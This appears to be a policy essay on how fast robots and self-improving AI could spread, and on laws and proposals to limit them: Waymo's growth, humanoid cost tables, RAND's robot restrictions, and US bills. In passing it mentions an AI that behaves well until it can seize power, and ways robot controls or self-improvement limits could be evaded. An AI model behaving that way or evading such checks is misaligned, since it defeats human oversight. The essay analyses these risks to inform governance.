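Driverless taxis also started slowly, but they may now be spreading quickly. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, first gave a passenger a ride on public roads with nobody else in the car in 2015, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The project is now a separate company called Waymo. It had about 4,000 cars by October 2026, 11 years after the 2015 ride, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counts 15 US metropolitan areas with a service.

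Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. That fivefold increase in 14 months would mean doubling the fleet every six months, as fast as humanoid production has grown since 2022. But plans often slip. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo hopes to reach 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo also needs more teleoperators.

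Demand is growing too. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive.

The difficulty of making driverless taxis safe and affordable delayed them more than the lack of federal legislation did. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set federal rules for driverless cars, but passed neither. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an opinion piece, blames bad-faith arguments by safety advocates. Waymo expanded anyway under state rules.

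Waymo's history fits Lee's estimate that going from a capable prototype to mass use takes 10 to 20 years. But it also shows that adoption can speed up after a slow first decade, because a company that has solved the safety problem in one city can reuse most of the solution in the next. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of robots in use might therefore see little change for years and then have only a short time to react.

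### Why a humanoid is often a bad buy

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Such prices are plausible, since Unitree already sells its small G1 for about $13,500. But the calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never breaks down and needs no supervision. A fuller calculation is

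cost of an hour's work = (price ÷ hours the robot lasts + repairs and energy + supervision) ÷ output compared with a person's.

The table applies this to four hypothetical robots that compete with a $30-an-hour worker. The fragile ones last 2,000 working hours and the durable one lasts 20,000. One worker watches five robots when they need supervision.

| Robot | Price per hour of use | Repairs and energy | Supervision | Output compared with a person's | Cost of an hour's work |
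|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, with poor AI | $15 | $5 | $6 | 50% | $52 |
| The same at half the price | $7.50 | $5 | $6 | 50% | $37 |
| Fragile, with good AI | $15 | $5 | None | 100% | $20 |
| Durable, with good AI | $1.50 | $1 | None | 100% | $2.50 |

Halving the first robot's price doesn't make it worth buying, but better AI does, even though the hardware is just as fragile. High costs may therefore protect people only while the software is poor. A sudden improvement in AI could make many existing designs profitable at once, which would give manufacturers a reason to expand their factories.

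Even a humanoid that is cheaper than a worker may lose to a simpler machine. Suppose a specialised machine can do 90% of a job for the equivalent of $3 an hour, and a person does the rest. The combination costs

0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $30 = $5.70 an hour.

That is far less than the $20 humanoid. Starship's robots, for example, have wheels instead of legs, and people load the groceries. Waymo built its AI driver into the car instead of putting a humanoid behind the wheel.

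If businesses keep choosing such combinations, most workplaces will still need people, which would block step 4, self-sufficiency. That would change with a durable humanoid that had good AI, or with an AI that could cheaply design another specialised machine for each task that people still did. Binder expects an automated economy to rely mostly on robot arms, self-driving excavators and similar machines, so an industrial explosion doesn't depend on humanoids becoming cheap.

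Cost also matters less to a buyer who isn't trying to make a profit. A ruler who feared that soldiers would desert might pay $52 an hour for a robot that wouldn't.

### Would AI spread like newly arrived workers?

In response to the argument from slow adoption, Binder says that AI able to do any job would spread more like skilled workers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. An employer doesn't have to redesign a factory to hire someone, because a new worker can learn how it already runs. Even if adoption took a few years, Binder thinks this would matter little compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

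Binder notes that businesses and consumers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most people use it only occasionally. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The working-hours figure is old, and it covers AI that helped with some tasks, not AI that could do a whole job.

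Waymo offers a more direct test for physical work. Its AI can do a taxi driver's main job, but Waymo has not spread the way newly arrived drivers would. It opens in a few cities at a time, and the latest three, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, brought the total to 14 in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Each new city requires cars, chargers, cleaners and permission. An AI that could do any job might map the streets, plan the depots and fill in the permit applications, but officials would still have to approve them. The comparison with arriving workers is therefore more convincing for office work than for work that needs new machines.

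Binder also argues that places that restrict the robots would lose out to rivals that don't. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building the robots, and the temptation to break the agreement would never go away.

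Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion about AI models, although they expect slower change. Nuclear non-proliferation has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no comparable bottleneck, and that hostile states can match the leading models within months.

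An agreement to limit robot production would be easier to verify than one to limit AI software, because new mines and factories are hard to hide. Getting governments to sign it would be harder than verifying it, since the countries with the most advanced robots would have the most to give up.

### Robot safety law

Most existing robot law is meant to prevent accidents. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, covers the widest range of robots among the EU, US and British rules that Perlo and colleagues reviewed. It sets requirements for emergency stops and for protecting people from getting trapped inside machines, and independent bodies test whether products comply. It also requires that machines with "self-evolving behaviour" not act beyond their "defined task and movement space".

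This last rule could become a real limit on step 2, because makers want to sell humanoids that do whatever the owner asks. Regulators would have to decide whether "housework" counts as a defined task. If it does, the rule restricts very little, but otherwise it could keep general-purpose robots out of European homes.

US rules are more fragmented. Drones must broadcast their identity and location, and a proposed programme, AV STEP, would require participating makers of driverless cars to disclose how they train and operate the cars. But Perlo and colleagues couldn't tell which agency would be responsible for other kinds of robots. The recent US block on new foreign-made humanoids is based on where they are made rather than what they can do.

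Perlo and colleagues left out China, where companies make most of the world's humanoids. According to Vermeer and colleagues, the Chinese government treats humanoids as a key area of technological competition and uses public resources to develop them. It therefore has a reason to avoid rules that would slow its manufacturers down, though good safety standards could help them sell abroad.

International standards fill some of the gaps. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, including how to assess their risks and stop them, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. Humanoids don't fit easily into rules designed for other machines, partly because a walking robot can fall when it loses power.

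Perlo and colleagues identify several larger gaps:

- No certification process exists for robots that move freely through homes, shops and schools. Today's consumer-safety laboratories test things like materials and locking mechanisms, not a robot's judgement.
- Few reliable tests measure whether a robot resists hacking, stays within its intended use or behaves in the real world as it did in simulation.
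- Rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague and inconsistent. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data about safety decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months.
- Governments haven't decided whether robots should be allowed to build other robots.

Only the last of these gaps directly concerns step 3. Closing the others would make robots safer but would not limit their number. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had also delayed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

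Certification can catch a robot that drops a pan of boiling water, but it is much less likely to catch an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. Product safety law also does little to restrain a government that wants the robots for itself.

### RAND's proposed restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues propose restrictions to guard against robots being hijacked. They want designers to give each robot only the abilities its job requires, which would limit the harm it could do if someone hacked it. They would also require certain levels of security and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities. The table lists some of their suggestions, along with the steps each would hinder and the most likely ways it could fail.

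| Suggestion | Step it would hinder | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Favour specialised robots | 2, because hijacked robots would be less useful | Demand for one machine that does many jobs |
| Keep AGI out of robots' control software | 2, because robots couldn't act intelligently by themselves | Disagreement about what counts as AGI |
| Allow updates only at authorised wired charging stations | 2, because attackers couldn't reach a whole fleet by radio | An attacker inside the manufacturer |
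| Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers | 2, for the same reason | Stolen access codes |
| Require remote shutdown and a safe place to stop | 5, because people could stop robots from a distance | People who are unwilling to use it |
| Ban fully automated production and delivery of hazardous materials | 4 and 6, because people would have to take part | Secret factories, or a country that ignores the ban |

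Some of these restrictions would make robots less useful. General-purpose language models already do better than specialised robot models at unfamiliar tasks, so keeping the most capable AI out of robots would sacrifice much of that ability. The puppeteer approach also needs a wireless connection to a data centre. A company could register the data centre as an authorised controller, but then anyone who took over the data centre would control the robots.

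Vermeer and colleagues admit that most, if not all, of the broad restrictions would have drawbacks, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Companies could follow the wording of a ban but evade its purpose, malicious builders would ignore it, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. They therefore recommend that most restrictions depend on where a robot works. A cleaning robot could go into almost any home or office but not a military command centre. Weaponised robots with general abilities and AGI would be illegal for all civilian uses.

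The paper argues for acting early because designs are still cheap to change, and the economics of humanoids strengthen that argument. Restricting humanoids costs businesses little as long as specialised machines and people can do most jobs more cheaply. Once durable humanoids cost less than people, businesses would lobby against the restrictions because they would lose a lot of money.

### Slowing self-improvement

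None of these limits on robots would stop AI from improving its own software. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a deal with China that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The deal would also require safety tests before companies released new models and ban uses such as designing biological weapons. At the same time, he wanted the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from using American models to train their own.

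In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would matter most if progress were very fast. A company that took a year to build each model would lose only two or three months per model. But if AI had cut that time to one month, the wait would raise it to three or four, and ten rounds of improvement would take 30 to 40 months instead of ten. The rule would therefore block the most dangerous version of step 1, in which each improvement arrives sooner than the last. Companies could get around it by improving their models in many small steps,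 none of which counted as "much stronger", or by using a new model secretly, though evaluators inside the companies would make that harder.

Restraint by one company achieves much less. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This supports Binder's point about rivalry and is a reason to want rules that bind every leading company.

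David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, but a waiting period for only the strongest models would mostly restrict the companies now ahead.

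Kapoor and Narayanan object to government approval of new models for a different reason. They think publicly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers would need ever stricter controls on what people could publish. They would rather make society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws. These measures would help whether an attack came from people or AI. But their objection is weaker against a speed limit on self-improvement, because the limit is meant to give supervisors time rather than keep models secret, and because automated AI research needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to track than software.

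### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness against self-improvement |
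|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Little beyond the shared measures | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | A company could use a model in its own research before releasing it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
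| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and its listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | It would not bind other countries |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting step 1, but its limits could take effect too late to matter in the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe. The 18-month wait might be short enough if a shortage of computing power or poor research judgement slowed AI's progress.

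Reason magazine objected in November that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be hard to define because companies already use AI to help build new models. Banning all such help would outlaw the way leading companies now work. If the ban covered only AI that designed its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by having someone approve each step without checking it.

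Lawmakers could instead set a threshold based on how much of the research people still do. They could start from Epoch AI's ratings of more than sixty research tasks and restrict any company that fully automated more than a certain share of those tasks. Inspectors would need access to the companies' internal systems to check this, and other countries would need to apply a similar threshold.
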